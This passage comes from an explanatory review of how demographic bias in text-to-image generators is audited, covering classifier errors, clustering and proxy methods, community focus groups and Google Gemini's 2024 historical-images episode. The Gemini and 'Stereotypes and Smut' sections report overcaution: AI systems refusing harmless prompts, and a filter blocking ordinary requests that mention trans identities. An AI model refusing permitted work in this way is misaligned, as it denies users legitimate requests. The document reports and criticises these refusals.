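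Target fairness and threshold fairness are not always easy to tell apart. The survey lists Naik and Nushi's study as target fairness in one place and as threshold fairness in another. Naik and Nushi did not treat their five-point band as a pass mark, although it looks like one. They warned that a model can match the labour statistics and still be unfair, because the workforce is itself the product of bias.

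Smith and colleagues also object that researchers rarely defend their targets. Equal shares of men and women and workforce shares both rest on a judgement about what pictures ought to show. The sensible baseline depends on the complaint. Training data are the right baseline to test whether a model distorts what it learned, but matching them does not show that a model is unbiased, since it could perfectly copy a very skewed collection. Workforce shares suit the complaint that pictures misinform people about who does a job. The complaint that a neutral word should not imply a gender at all requires equal shares, and SD 3 Medium's progress towards workforce shares does little to address it.

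*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives a worked example of a threshold. The researchers set equal shares as the target and a tolerance of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (feminine) to 1 (masculine). They took the worst gap across a range of guidance settings and put a margin of error around it. If the whole interval lies within the tolerance, the audit supports the claim of fairness. If the whole interval lies above the tolerance, the model violates the criterion. Any other result is inconclusive.

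For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the interval for "lawyer" was 0.367 to 0.468, a clear violation, and "librarian" also failed. "Scientist" was inconclusive, at 0.068 to 0.168. The adjustment by Kim and colleagues reduced all three gaps but did not change any of the conclusions.

The conclusion about scientists is even less certain than its interval shows, because the interval leaves out a source of error. To save time, the researchers trained a small model to predict the gender score without generating each image. For the scientist prompt, the model's predicted distribution differed from the real one by up to 0.093, almost the whole tolerance of 0.10. The researchers also give no reason for choosing that tolerance.

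Applying a strict threshold to real images also requires large samples. With 385 images and an even split between women and men, the margin of error is still five points, so a model could pass a five-point band only if its observed share exactly matched the target.

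## Stable Bias and the problem of assigning race and gender to generated faces

A generated person has no gender or race outside the picture, so auditors cannot check a label against a real identity, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. Most audits still need labels to count who appears, so auditors rely on software or a viewer's guess, though these labels can be badly wrong on generated faces. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tried to compare image generators without labelling the individual people they depict.

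### How software labels a face

FairFace and DeepFace, which many auditors use, rely on neural networks trained on portraits. The software scores a face against a fixed list of labels and reports the highest-scoring one. FairFace's list has two genders and seven racial groups. CLIP, the encoder described earlier, has no fixed list. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) explains that CLIP can sort pictures into any classes the auditor names by comparing each picture with a phrase for each class and picking the most similar phrase.

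Researchers usually test race and gender classifiers on generated images whose prompts named the group. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three classifiers on 1,832 faces cropped from images made with prompts such as "a group of three Black women". FairFace matched the race in the prompt for 95.7% of the faces, CLIP for 95.3% and DeepFace for 87.7%. All three matched gender more often, at 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.7% respectively.

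These figures are probably optimistic. The researchers left out Middle Eastern and Latino faces because classifiers often confuse them with other groups. An image model prompted for a Black woman may also exaggerate the features it associates with those words, making the face easier to label than one from a neutral prompt. *Embedding Arithmetic* used six racial groups instead of four and found that CLIP had trouble identifying race.

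*Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) reports that DeepFace did worse on Middle Eastern, Latino and Asian faces in 1,110 generated images, had trouble classifying race in greyscale pictures, and underestimated ages, especially men's.

DeepFace's errors on gender can be much larger. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion, naming a gender and a race in every prompt. When the prompt for version 2.1 gave no further description, DeepFace's gender label matched it for 99.6% of the men but only 51.1% of the women, and for only 32.5% of the Black women. FairFace's label matched for 96.8% of the same women, so Stable Diffusion had evidently drawn women and DeepFace had mislabelled them.

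Errors like these distort the count because they mostly go in one direction. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) points out that the error in a measured share depends on the classifier's accuracy for each group, not just on its average. Let $p$ be the true share of women, $a_W$ the fraction of women that the software labels correctly, and $a_M$ the same fraction for men. The share it reports is then, on average,

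$$\hat{p} = a_W\,p + (1 - a_M)(1 - p)$$

A set with equal numbers of women and men would appear to be only 26% women at DeepFace's accuracy on the faces from version 2.1, and 49% women at FairFace's.

This matters for *Newer Is Not Fairer*, which used DeepFace to compare versions of Stable Diffusion and dismissed as implausible a classifier error large enough to explain its results. DeepFace labelled 22.7% of the people from version 2.1 as women. If its accuracy was as low as in the test by Doh and colleagues, the true share was about 44%. The error was probably smaller, because a hand check of 50 images found two mistakes, when that error rate would have produced about 11. Doh and colleagues had also cropped their pictures to the face, which may have made the task harder. The audit's main conclusion therefore probably holds, but its exact percentages and the differences between versions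 are less certain than they look.

One partial remedy is to compare two sets of pictures labelled by the same software, since an error that affects both equally largely cancels out. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men* (2026) does this with the faces that eight models produce for emotion prompts and for neutral ones. But the error can change with the prompt. When Doh and her co-authors added "unhappy", DeepFace's accuracy for women on version 2.1 fell from 51.1% to 11.3%. An auditor using DeepFace would therefore count far fewer women in the unhappy pictures, even if the model had drawn just as many. FairFace's accuracy fell much less, from 96.8% to 91.3%.

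### What the categories leave out

Even an error-free classifier could only assign labels from its list. FairFace has no label for non-binary people, people of mixed race, Indigenous Americans or Pacific Islanders. An auditor could add these groups to CLIP's list, but many have no distinctive look for the software to recognise. AlDahoul and colleagues, who trained their own classifier on FairFace's categories, stress that it predicts perceived gender and race, and that the categories don't cover the full range of either.

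Categories from the US census also fit other countries poorly, and "Hispanic" is awkward even in the United States because Hispanic people can be of any race. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men* compared generated faces with the world's population using only four groups. It had to assign most countries entirely to one group, and it put India and Latin America together under "Others".

A broad label can hide a stereotype too. Doh and colleagues found that both versions of Stable Diffusion generated only faces that looked Chinese, Korean or Japanese when prompted with "Asian". A count of Asian faces would not reveal that South Asians were missing.

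Some auditors measure skin tone instead of race, or in addition to it, often on the Fitzpatrick or Monk scale. Neither scale indicates race, since people of one race can have very different skin tones. Auditors can instead use CIELAB, a colour system designed so that equal distances look like roughly equal differences. It describes a colour by its lightness ($L^*$, from 0 for black to 100 for white), its position between green and red ($a^*$), and its position between blue and yellow ($b^*$).

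*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) used both race labels and a skin-tone scale to compare 3,200 pictures from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The pictures came from four plain prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic". DeepFace labelled about 96% of Gemini's people and 97% of GPT's as white, but the two models differed in skin tone. On the Monk scale, where higher numbers mean darker skin, GPT's pictures averaged about 3.5, while Gemini's averaged between 4.2 and 5.1 depending on the prompt.

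This difference may not come from the skin itself. DeepFace labelled 94% of Gemini's people as women, compared with 29% of GPT's, and the women often wore blush, which reddens the cheeks and raises the Monk score. Balestri corrected for coloured lighting by using the brightest part of the background as a reference for white, but that correction cannot remove the effect of makeup. Earlier experiments that Balestri cites also found that lighting, camera and background can shift a reading by more than one Monk shade, about as much as the difference between the two products.

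### Comparing professions with a reference set

Luccioni and two of her three co-authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The team tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2. They first built a reference set of images from prompts that named an identity, in the form "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". Four options for gender (man, woman, non-binary person and unspecified) and 17 for ethnicity gave 68 prompts. Each system generated ten images per prompt, for a total of 2,040.

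They then generated portraits of people in different jobs, using prompts that didn't name a gender or ethnicity. In the first version of the study, from March 2023, they used 150 job titles, each on its own and with each of 20 adjectives, such as "compassionate" and "stubborn". With the reference set, this made 96,540 images. The final version, from November 2023, covers 146 jobs.

To compare the two sets, the researchers turned each picture into an embedding with BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. They gave BLIP the picture and asked which word best described the person's appearance. They then averaged the numbers BLIP used to represent the question after processing the picture, and did not use its answer. They intended this to focus the embedding on the person rather than the background.

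Next, they sorted the reference pictures into 24 clusters, starting with each picture on its own and repeatedly merging the two groups whose merger added least to the variation within groups. They then assigned every job picture to the cluster with the closest average embedding. They did not assign a gender or race to any picture. They could only say that a portrait of, for example, a laboratory technician looked most like the pictures in a cluster that came mainly from prompts for Black women. The reference set thus shows how each system's pictures change when the identity in the prompt changes, which is close to the idea behind counterfactual prompts.

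The largest cluster held 40.1% of the job pictures. Its reference images came mostly from prompts for white men and for people of unspecified gender or ethnicity. Four clusters in which "woman" was a leading phrase together held 25.5%.

In the first version, the researchers also used entropy to measure how evenly each system's pictures were spread over the clusters, with base-2 logarithms and without scaling the maximum to 1. With 12 clusters, all three systems scored about 3.4 on the reference set, close to the maximum of 3.58. On the job pictures, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 2.30, Stable Diffusion 2 scored 1.86 and DALL·E 2 scored 1.36, equivalent to an even spread over about 4.9, 3.6 and 2.6 clusters. All three systems could therefore produce varied people when the prompt asked for them, but DALL·E 2's pictures varied least when the prompt named only a job. More than 97% of its pictures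 of CEOs fell into the cluster associated with white men.

For the final version, the researchers ranked the jobs by the share of US workers in each who were women, then divided the list into fifths. The table compares that share with the share of pictures in clusters where "woman" was a leading phrase.

| Jobs | US workforce | SD 1.4 | SD 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
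| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce at both ends of the ranking but fell well short in the more balanced jobs. DALL·E 2 fell short everywhere. Ranking jobs by the share of Black workers gave a similar result. In the top fifth, where 22.1% of workers are Black, the clusters that featured "Black" contained 16.8% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4.5% from DALL·E 2.

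The researchers used DALL·E 2 through its API and could not tell whether OpenAI was rewriting their prompts or had changed the model between sessions.

As a second measure, "Stable Bias" used software to caption each picture. Among captions that mentioned a gender, women accounted for 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2, compared with 47% of the workforce. The clusters had put the three systems in the same order. But almost every caption specified a gender, and none used the word "non-binary", so this measure brought back the binary labels that the clusters had avoided.

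The team also tested 11 popular models derived from Stable Diffusion and found that the diversity of their images varied with how developers had adapted them. It released its images and code, and web tools for browsing the pictures, comparing the average face for each job, and finding similar images. By mid-2025, Hugging Face listed most of the tools with a runtime error. The released files include the precomputed clusters, so other researchers can still check the analysis.

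### Testing the clusters

The method reduces the need for categories but does not remove it. The researchers chose the identity phrases, starting from the US census, and an appearance that none of the phrases produces has no cluster of its own. BLIP was trained on captioned web pictures, so its similarity scores may reflect the same stereotypes the audit is meant to detect.

Stable Bias also went back to gender and ethnicity categories when comparing its clusters with labour statistics. A cluster counted towards the figures for women if "woman" was among its top two gender phrases, and towards those for Black workers if "Black" was among its top four ethnicity phrases. These rules are loose enough that the leading phrase was "Southeast Asian" in the largest cluster that counted as Black, and "non-binary" in one that counted towards women. The percentages in the table are therefore only rough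 estimates of how many women a viewer would see.

Another problem is that the reference pictures came from the systems under test. Luccioni and her co-authors noticed many stereotypical Native American headdresses in the images. If a model shows Native Americans mainly in headdresses, its reference clusters will reflect that costume. A picture of a laboratory technician who looked Native American but wore a white coat might fall into another cluster, and the audit would miss it.

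The number of clusters is also a choice, and the headline figure depends on it. With 12 clusters, the one associated with white men held an average of about 60% of the job pictures across the three systems, compared with 40.1% for the largest cluster when there were 24. The difference mostly comes from where the cluster boundaries fall. With 24 clusters, two others also came mainly from prompts for men and for white people or people of unspecified ethnicity, and the three together held about 58%.

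The ranking of the systems is more consistent. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the most varied and DALL·E 2 the least with either 12 or 48 clusters, and with either BLIP or CLIP embeddings. With CLIP and 12 clusters, however, the gap between the two systems was only about half as large.

Very fine clusters seem to reflect each system's visual style as well as the people shown. With 48 clusters, one dominated by Hispanic and Latina women had 97% of its reference pictures from DALL·E 2, while another with similar prompts had 98% from the two versions of Stable Diffusion. A picture generated from a job prompt might land in one or the other because of how the system renders light or texture. A better test of stability would be to generate a new reference set with reworded prompts and see whether the same clusters form.

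### Places, jobs and surnames as proxies for race

Luccioni and her co-authors named ethnicity in their reference prompts and avoided labelling the pictures. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) instead uses prompts that never mention race. They name an occupation, a place or a surname that correlates with race in the United States, and software then labels the race of each person in the pictures.

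The idea comes from US anti-discrimination law. Direct proof of intent is rare, so unequal treatment of job applicants with "ethnic" names, or of mortgage applicants from certain neighbourhoods, can serve as evidence instead. Mucher and her co-authors also hope that a public institution could use such an audit without appearing to impose racial quotas, which US courts reject.

The team chose 50 examples of each proxy and generated 100 pictures per prompt with each of three models (Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell), for a total of 45,000 pictures. Every prompt asked for a plain ID photo to limit differences in pose and lighting. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, then labelled each person as white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other.

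Two of the researchers labelled 300 of the pictures themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected from chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The two people had an agreement score of 0.786 with each other and an average of 0.715 with Gemini. Gemini therefore agreed with them almost as much as they agreed with each other, but even the two people often disagreed. Agreement on the Hispanic label was much lower, at 0.463 on a related measure for several raters. Gemini often chose "Hispanic" where the researchers saw a white person.

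To compare the labels with census data, the team used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares:

$$TVD(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

A distance of 0.31 means that 31% of the pictures would have to change group to match the census. The average distance was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion. Even a model that matched the census perfectly would score about 0.06 on 100 pictures by chance, far too little to explain these results.

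Using different proxies revealed gaps that an audit of jobs alone would have missed. All three models showed too few Black people overall. Imagen's largest shortfalls came from prompts that named places, such as "a person from Baltimore", or surnames. Its share of Black people fell below the census share for every prompt where the census share was above 5%. Surnames with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, gave results close to the census in all three models.

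Imagen and Flux Schnell also overrepresented white people. The true excess may be larger than reported, because Gemini labels some white-looking people as Hispanic. The same error casts doubt on the finding that Imagen overrepresents Hispanic people in images generated from prompts about places.

The team presents its method as free of any built-in definition of fairness, but using US census data as the baseline already determines which shares count as a disparity. Stable Diffusion scored worst partly because it showed many Asian people, for example as CEOs. Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that it would have scored better against the world's population. They do not argue that models should match the census, and they leave that decision to the institutions that use the audit.

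They had found neighbouring Monk shades hard to tell apart by sampling colours, so they measured skin tone by using software to find the skin in each picture and converting its average colour to CIELAB. The results nearly reversed the ranking by race. Stable Diffusion, whose racial mix was furthest from the census, had the darkest and most varied skin tones. Among people labelled Black, its average lightness was 31.5, compared with 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen. A count by race would miss this difference. Shadows and lighting can affect the measurement, but the difference of more than 16 points is large, and all the prompts asked for the same style of photo.

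The team also measured how much the faces resembled each other, using face embeddings from the tool InsightFace. In all three models, people labelled Black looked more alike than people in other groups, which may be a sign of stereotyping. Part of this similarity could come from InsightFace itself, if its embeddings distinguish Black faces less well. Its gender classifier was among those that did worst on Black women in Doh and her co-authors' tests. The result for Imagen's darkest faces is also uncertain because it rests on only 40 pictures.

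## Audits made with the people depicted

Software can count how many people in a set of pictures look like women, with the errors described above, but it cannot determine whether a picture demeans the person it shows, makes their culture look exotic or leaves out what matters most to them. That takes someone who knows the group well, and often someone who belongs to it. Starting in 2023, several teams showed generated pictures to people from the groups named in the prompts and asked them what the models had got right and wrong.

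### Missing and misplaced cultures

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues ran focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well, many of them academics or workers in museums and the arts. Each group had seven to nine people from one country and met twice for 90 minutes. Between the meetings, participants suggested prompts, which the Google researchers turned into a set of 120. The researchers ran each prompt through two of four models (Google's Imagen and Parti, DALL·E and Stable Diffusion) and kept the first two images from each. At the second meeting, each participant commented on the images for four or five prompts.

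Some images missed the subject altogether. The models could imitate Monet but not the Pakistani painter Sadequain. For "Heer Ranjha", a love story set in rural Punjab, they produced a man dressed like a monarch and no woman.

Other images replaced one culture with a more dominant one. The prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches. Prompts about South Asia produced clothes that Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants considered Indian, and images for "Bangladeshi Language Day", a holiday that honours the Bengali language, contained Hindi text. Prompts about India produced mostly upper-caste, North Indian subjects.

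Participants also recognised stereotypes from films and postcards. The prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced dusty streets with rickshaws, and a Pakistani participant noticed that the city's old frescoes and woodwork were missing. In images of a political protest in Pakistan, every man wore traditional dress, though Western clothes are common there. Counting the people in the images by gender or skin tone would not have revealed these problems.

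The study cannot show how often these faults occur, and Qadri and colleagues do not claim that it does. Even if both of a model's images for a prompt show poverty, the true share of such images could be as low as 16%. The team also recruited only English speakers and suspects that most were urban and upper-class.

Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, used more images per prompt and drew participants from more countries. They generated 50 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and interviewed 14 of the model's users, who represented 12 nationalities. Each interviewee chose two prompts that matched their own gender or nationality, such as "a front-facing photo of a man from Canada", and ranked the images by how well they met expectations.

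A Canadian man of Asian descent and a woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh saw nobody they identified with in the images, though the woman said she understood that she belonged to a minority. An Indian man from a city thought it made sense that the images of India looked rural, since most Indians live in the countryside, but he had still hoped to see one or two people like himself.

A model can match a census and still leave people from small groups feeling erased, and none of the usual baselines measures this. If a community makes up 1% of a country's population, a set of 50 images from a perfectly proportional model would include none of its members about 60% of the time.

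The same team also gave 133 crowdworkers the 50 images for "a person". Each worker picked 20 and arranged them in a diamond-shaped grid, from most to least like what they expected. The researchers measured how typical each image was by its average cosine similarity to the other 49. Four of the five most typical images each appeared in only 31 to 39 grids, while random picking would have put each in about 53. The fifth appeared in 74, but 39 people placed it in the single bottom cell. The image that people most often placed near the top ranked 40th for typicality.

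The model's usual output was therefore far from what these people expected. But their expectations differed, since even the favourite was in the top three cells for only 19 of them.

Another of the team's measurements is less convincing. A Venezuelan interviewee complained that the women in her images all had the same nose, and Ghosh and colleagues report that similarity scores of 0.62 to 0.79 confirm this. But the images of "a person" scored 0.67 to 0.83, so by this measure the Venezuelan women were, if anything, less alike. The interviewee may still be right, because a similarity score for the whole image can easily fail to reflect a single shared feature.

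### Disability and the wheelchair

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who found that models repeatedly produced the same reductive image of each disability. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) summarises earlier research with disabled participants in similar terms. The models tended to show wheelchair users and people who looked sad or lonely, and the equipment was sometimes more visible than the person.

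The stereotype that disabled people use wheelchairs becomes clear only over many pictures, because a single picture of a wheelchair user is not wrong. After participants in the focus groups had identified what to count, *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) used software that detects what each image contains to measure how common it was. Nearly 100% of the images for "a person with a disability" included a wheelchair.

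The focus groups disliked having to reword prompts until the results were varied enough, and rewording may not work. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations of Disability, Health, and Accessibility*, 21 people wrote and edited their own prompts on these subjects, and the edits largely failed to improve the images.

*Is What You Ask For What You Get?* tried a more technical remedy, negative prompting, which replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with something the user does not want, such as "wheelchair", so that guidance pushes the image away from it. This can remove the wheelchair, but the wheelchair may be the only sign that the person is disabled. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how people prompt for and assess images of disabled people. Participants wanted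 the subjects to "look" disabled, and sometimes reproduced stereotypes as a result.

Most of these studies did not compare generated pictures with pictures from other media, so they could not show whether the models were worse. *Comparing Images of Depression in Mass Media and AI-Generated Pictures* (2026) asked people with depression and young people about both kinds of picture. Respondents found stereotypes in both, but judged the AI pictures more stereotypical and less realistic.

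### Blocked prompts and unpopular fixes

For *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) wrote 231 prompts by combining ten sentence templates with terms such as "transgender woman", "nonbinary person" and plain "man". They ran the prompts through DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and six annotators labelled 984 of the images. The annotators marked nudity in 12% of the images for trans terms and 14% for two-spirit, an identity term used by some Indigenous North Americans. Both shares were significantly higher than for prompts that did not mention trans status. Images for prompts with the word "cisgender" also showed nudity 8% of the time, so the researchers suspect that "gender" itself triggers some of it.

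The products' safety filters did not solve this, and they also blocked harmless requests. One template described a smiling person stroking their dog on a couch. DALL·E 2 accepted it for "man", "woman" and "person" but refused some versions with "trans", "transgender" or "cisgender". The researchers think the filter reacted to "stroking" next to one of these words. Stable Diffusion replaced some images of a "transgender man at a corporate event" with the black squares it uses to mark sexual content, yet it let through graphic images of genitalia.

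The interviewees in the study by Ghosh and colleagues also saw the black squares. The squares replaced eight of the 50 images for "woman from Venezuela", and the Venezuelan interviewee was "too mad to talk" when she learned what they meant. An audit that discards every image without a visible person would not report these squares.

Ungless and her co-authors then asked 35 non-cisgender people to rate seven policies for such prompts from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 7 (extremely satisfied), with 4 as neutral.

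| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Train on more images of non-cisgender people | 5.3 |
| Change nothing | 3.5 |
| Generate the image with a warning that it might offend | 3.0 |
| Ignore the identity term but add a flag, pin or symbol | 2.8 |
| Ignore the identity term and tell the user | 2.7 |
| Ignore all gender terms | 2.5 |
| Ignore only non-cisgender terms | 2.0 |

Respondents disliked the existing behaviour but preferred it to every quick fix. Many feared that a model that ignored their identity would erase them, and some felt that a warning label implied that being trans was offensive. Even the favourite policy worried some respondents, because a labelled collection of trans people's photos could help someone build software to recognise trans people. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) discuss how disabled communities could help shape the data that AI developers use. Such involvement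 might ease these fears if the community controlled access to the data.

These ratings come from a narrow group. All 35 respondents knew something about AI, about 30 were white, and 34 lived in North America, Europe or Australia. The models often gave transgender women conspicuously masculine features, but none of the four respondents who also gave longer interviews was a transgender woman.

### Disagreement within a group

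People from the same group often disagreed about what was harmful, and averages can hide this. The ratings for warning labels had two peaks, because some respondents found a warning acceptable as a temporary measure while most did not. Among the Indian participants in the South Asian study, only those from an oppressed caste described in detail how the models degraded Dalits, the communities at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. For example, a Dalit academic pointed out that images of a Dalit family celebrating Diwali showed an upper-caste celebration. If the researchers had kept only the problems that most Indian participants noticed, they would have left this one out.

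Some participants disagreed about whether better pictures are desirable at all. One participant from India hoped that image generators would draw attention to neglected folk art. Another feared that cheap copies would push the artists further into obscurity, and a Pakistani participant thought it might be better to opt out.

A larger sample would show how common each view is but would not determine which one a developer should follow. Mack's participants suggested avoiding some of these choices by showing several clearly different people for each prompt. This helps with a stereotype that is harmful mainly through repetition, such as the wheelchair, but much less with a picture that is degrading on its own.

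### ViSAGe and the list of visible stereotypes

Auditors can learn from interviews what to look for, but they cannot measure how widespread a problem is by showing 36 people a few images each. In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) tested stereotypes about 135 nationalities. Two of them, Rida Qadri and Remi Denton, had also worked on the South Asian study.

The team started from SeeGULL, a collection of written stereotypes that links nationalities to attributes, such as Mexicans to sombreros. Many attributes cannot appear in a picture, so three annotators judged whether each of the 1,994 attributes was visible. The team kept the 385 that all three considered visible, including "sombrero" and "poor", and dropped others such as "kind" and "talkative".

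Next, the team generated 15 images per nationality with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Annotators saw each image without the nationality, alongside that nationality's visible stereotypes and an equal number of random visible attributes, and marked the ones they could see. This produced judgements on 40,057 pairs of image and attribute. If $L_{\text{stereo}}$ is the average rate at which annotators marked the stereotypes for a nationality, and $L_{\text{random}}$ the rate for the random attributes, the score is

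$$\theta = \frac{L_{\text{stereo}}}{L_{\text{random}}}$$

If annotators mark stereotypes 30% of the time and random attributes 10% of the time, $\theta$ is 3, which was about the average across nationalities. For Nigerians it was 27. For Swedes and several others it was infinite or undefined, because nobody marked a random attribute. The extreme scores are unreliable because each nationality had only 15 images and many had few listed stereotypes. The average is more trustworthy, and some details match the focus groups' complaints. Annotators marked "poor" in about half of the images of Bangladeshis.

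A second test used CLIP embeddings to compare each nationality's default images with images from prompts that added a stereotype or another attribute. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default images were closer to the stereotyped ones. Images of "a rich Bangladeshi person" looked much like images of "a poor Bangladeshi person", while images of rich and poor Swiss people were easy to tell apart.

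ViSAGe covers far more countries than the focus groups did, but it can detect only the stereotypes on its list, not omissions such as a missing Dalit festival. The list includes "brown" as a stereotype of Indians, so an ordinary picture of a brown-skinned Indian raises the score. The study's ratings of offensiveness come from earlier judgements of the words, not from people who had seen the pictures, and all its annotators lived in the United States. Jha and colleagues recommend that future versions involve the affected communities.

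Detail from a small study can disappear when a larger one cites it. The *ViSAGe* paper introduces the second test by citing earlier findings that image models have a "very homogenized lens". In the South Asian study, the Dalit academic used this phrase to object that images of Indian dancers showed mainly upper-caste dances. ViSAGe treats Indians as a single group, so it cannot test her objection.

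### THUMB cards

Many large audits leave out why a measured skew would matter and to whom. Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, propose a standard form, the THUMB card (Text-to-image Harms-informed Use-case-aligned Metrics of gender Bias), on which auditors must state this alongside their choice of metric. Auditors also describe where people will use the model, how bias might appear there, which harms they suspect, and how to test for them, with an example. The amount of testing depends on the risk category that the European Union's AI Act would give that use.

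The paper includes three completed cards, for police sketches, public communication, and educational or creative images. In the police example, an officer requests a sketch of a robber without stating a gender. The auditor suspects that the model will default to men, or that it will produce a man even when the witness says the robber was a woman. Because a sketch could mislead an investigation, the card specifies three kinds of evidence: counts of perceived gender, comparisons of embeddings, and tests of practical effects, such as how often a safety filter flags each gender. It also specifies repeating the tests with other seeds and wordings. For a classroom illustration, the same default to men would need a much lighter check, based mainly on counts.

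Luna and colleagues treat each harm as a hypothesis and say that a skew does not prove harm by itself. This improves on audits that report how far results are from equal shares and leave readers to assume that the gap is harmful. It also makes irrelevant metrics easier to spot. For example, equal numbers of male and female suspects would not show that a sketch matches the witness's description.

The cards' metrics often cannot test the harms named beside them, so the cards still do not show whether a skew is harmful. To detect demeaning pictures, they rely largely on software that flags sexual content. If the software flags pictures of women at a higher rate, the cause could be the pictures or a bias in the software, as with OpenAI's filter for training images. The black squares suggest that both play a part. Of the 38 methods in the paper's catalogue, 28 begin by assigning a gender to the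 people shown. Only one compares the pictures with what users expected, and only one measures the pictures' effect on viewers' implicit bias.

A team could also complete a card without speaking to anyone from the group depicted, since the card has no field for who suggested a harm or who disagreed. Luna and colleagues based the cards on existing research and covered only gender. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the whole procedure, and suggest testing it with developers, auditors and policymakers, but do not mention the people depicted.

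## Google Gemini's historical images and the correction that went too far, 2024

In early February 2024, Google added image generation, including images of people, to its conversational app Gemini. Within three weeks, the app had produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) also reported that it appeared to refuse to show white people. Most earlier audits had faulted image generators for showing too narrow a range of people, but Gemini was showing a range that contradicted historical facts.

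### Google's explanation

Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on Thursday 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. A day later it published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), in which Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems, such as sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google also wanted users who asked for football players or someone walking a dog to see people of more than one ethnicity.

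Raghavan named two failures. The tuning made no exception for prompts that "should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. He denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

The missing exception explains the images of Vikings well. Excess caution explains why Gemini refused harmless prompts, but not why it would refuse mainly when users asked for white people, as critics alleged. To test that allegation, someone would have to send the same request many times, change only the group, and count the refusals. Raghavan's post contains no such count, and the pause then prevented outsiders from making one. Raghavan also did not specify whether "tuning" meant changes to the model, silent edits to prompts like those OpenAI made in 2022, or both.

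Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). He promised better testing and a stricter launch process. Google began restoring the feature in late August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers.

### Why the same instruction works for firefighters

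A product that diversifies its pictures has to decide which prompts leave a person's demographic group open. The simplest way is to look for words such as "woman" or "Asian". This rule treats "a firefighter", "a Viking" and "a signer of the Declaration of Independence" as equally neutral, because none of them contains such a word. But the last two refer to particular people in history, and the facts about those people determine what the user didn't specify.

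Both men and women work as firefighters, so auditors can criticise the gender of generated firefighters only by looking at the shares across many pictures. All the signers were men, so a single picture showing a signer as a woman is wrong. If a product made each person a woman with a probability of one half, its firefighters would come close to equal shares, but a set of four signers would be all male only (1/2)⁴ of the time, or about 6%.

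Switching the rule off for every historical prompt would not be enough. Allied soldiers in the Second World War came from India and West Africa as well as Europe and North America, and a model that defaults to white faces would misrepresent them too. The product needs information about who took part, which the wording of the prompt does not provide.

### The cost in historical accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much a general diversity instruction reduces accuracy. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, propose historical events and groups of participants. Software then searched Wikipedia for passages about each group, and GPT-4o used these to label which races or genders had taken part. This produced 756 test cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Two volunteers checked 130 of them and judged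 about 93% of the labels correct.

DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 generated pictures of the participants, first from a plain prompt and then with each of two diversity instructions adapted from earlier studies. FairFace labelled the faces using its seven racial groups and two genders. One of the study's main scores is the share of these groups that a picture gets right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{groups correctly shown} + \text{groups correctly absent}}{\text{all groups}}$$

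Suppose everyone at an event was white, but a picture of it shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture correctly includes white people and correctly leaves out four other groups, so it scores 5/7, or 71%. The two groups it wrongly includes give an excess of 2/7, or 29%. The table gives the average results for race with DALL·E 3.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Excess groups |
|---|---|---|
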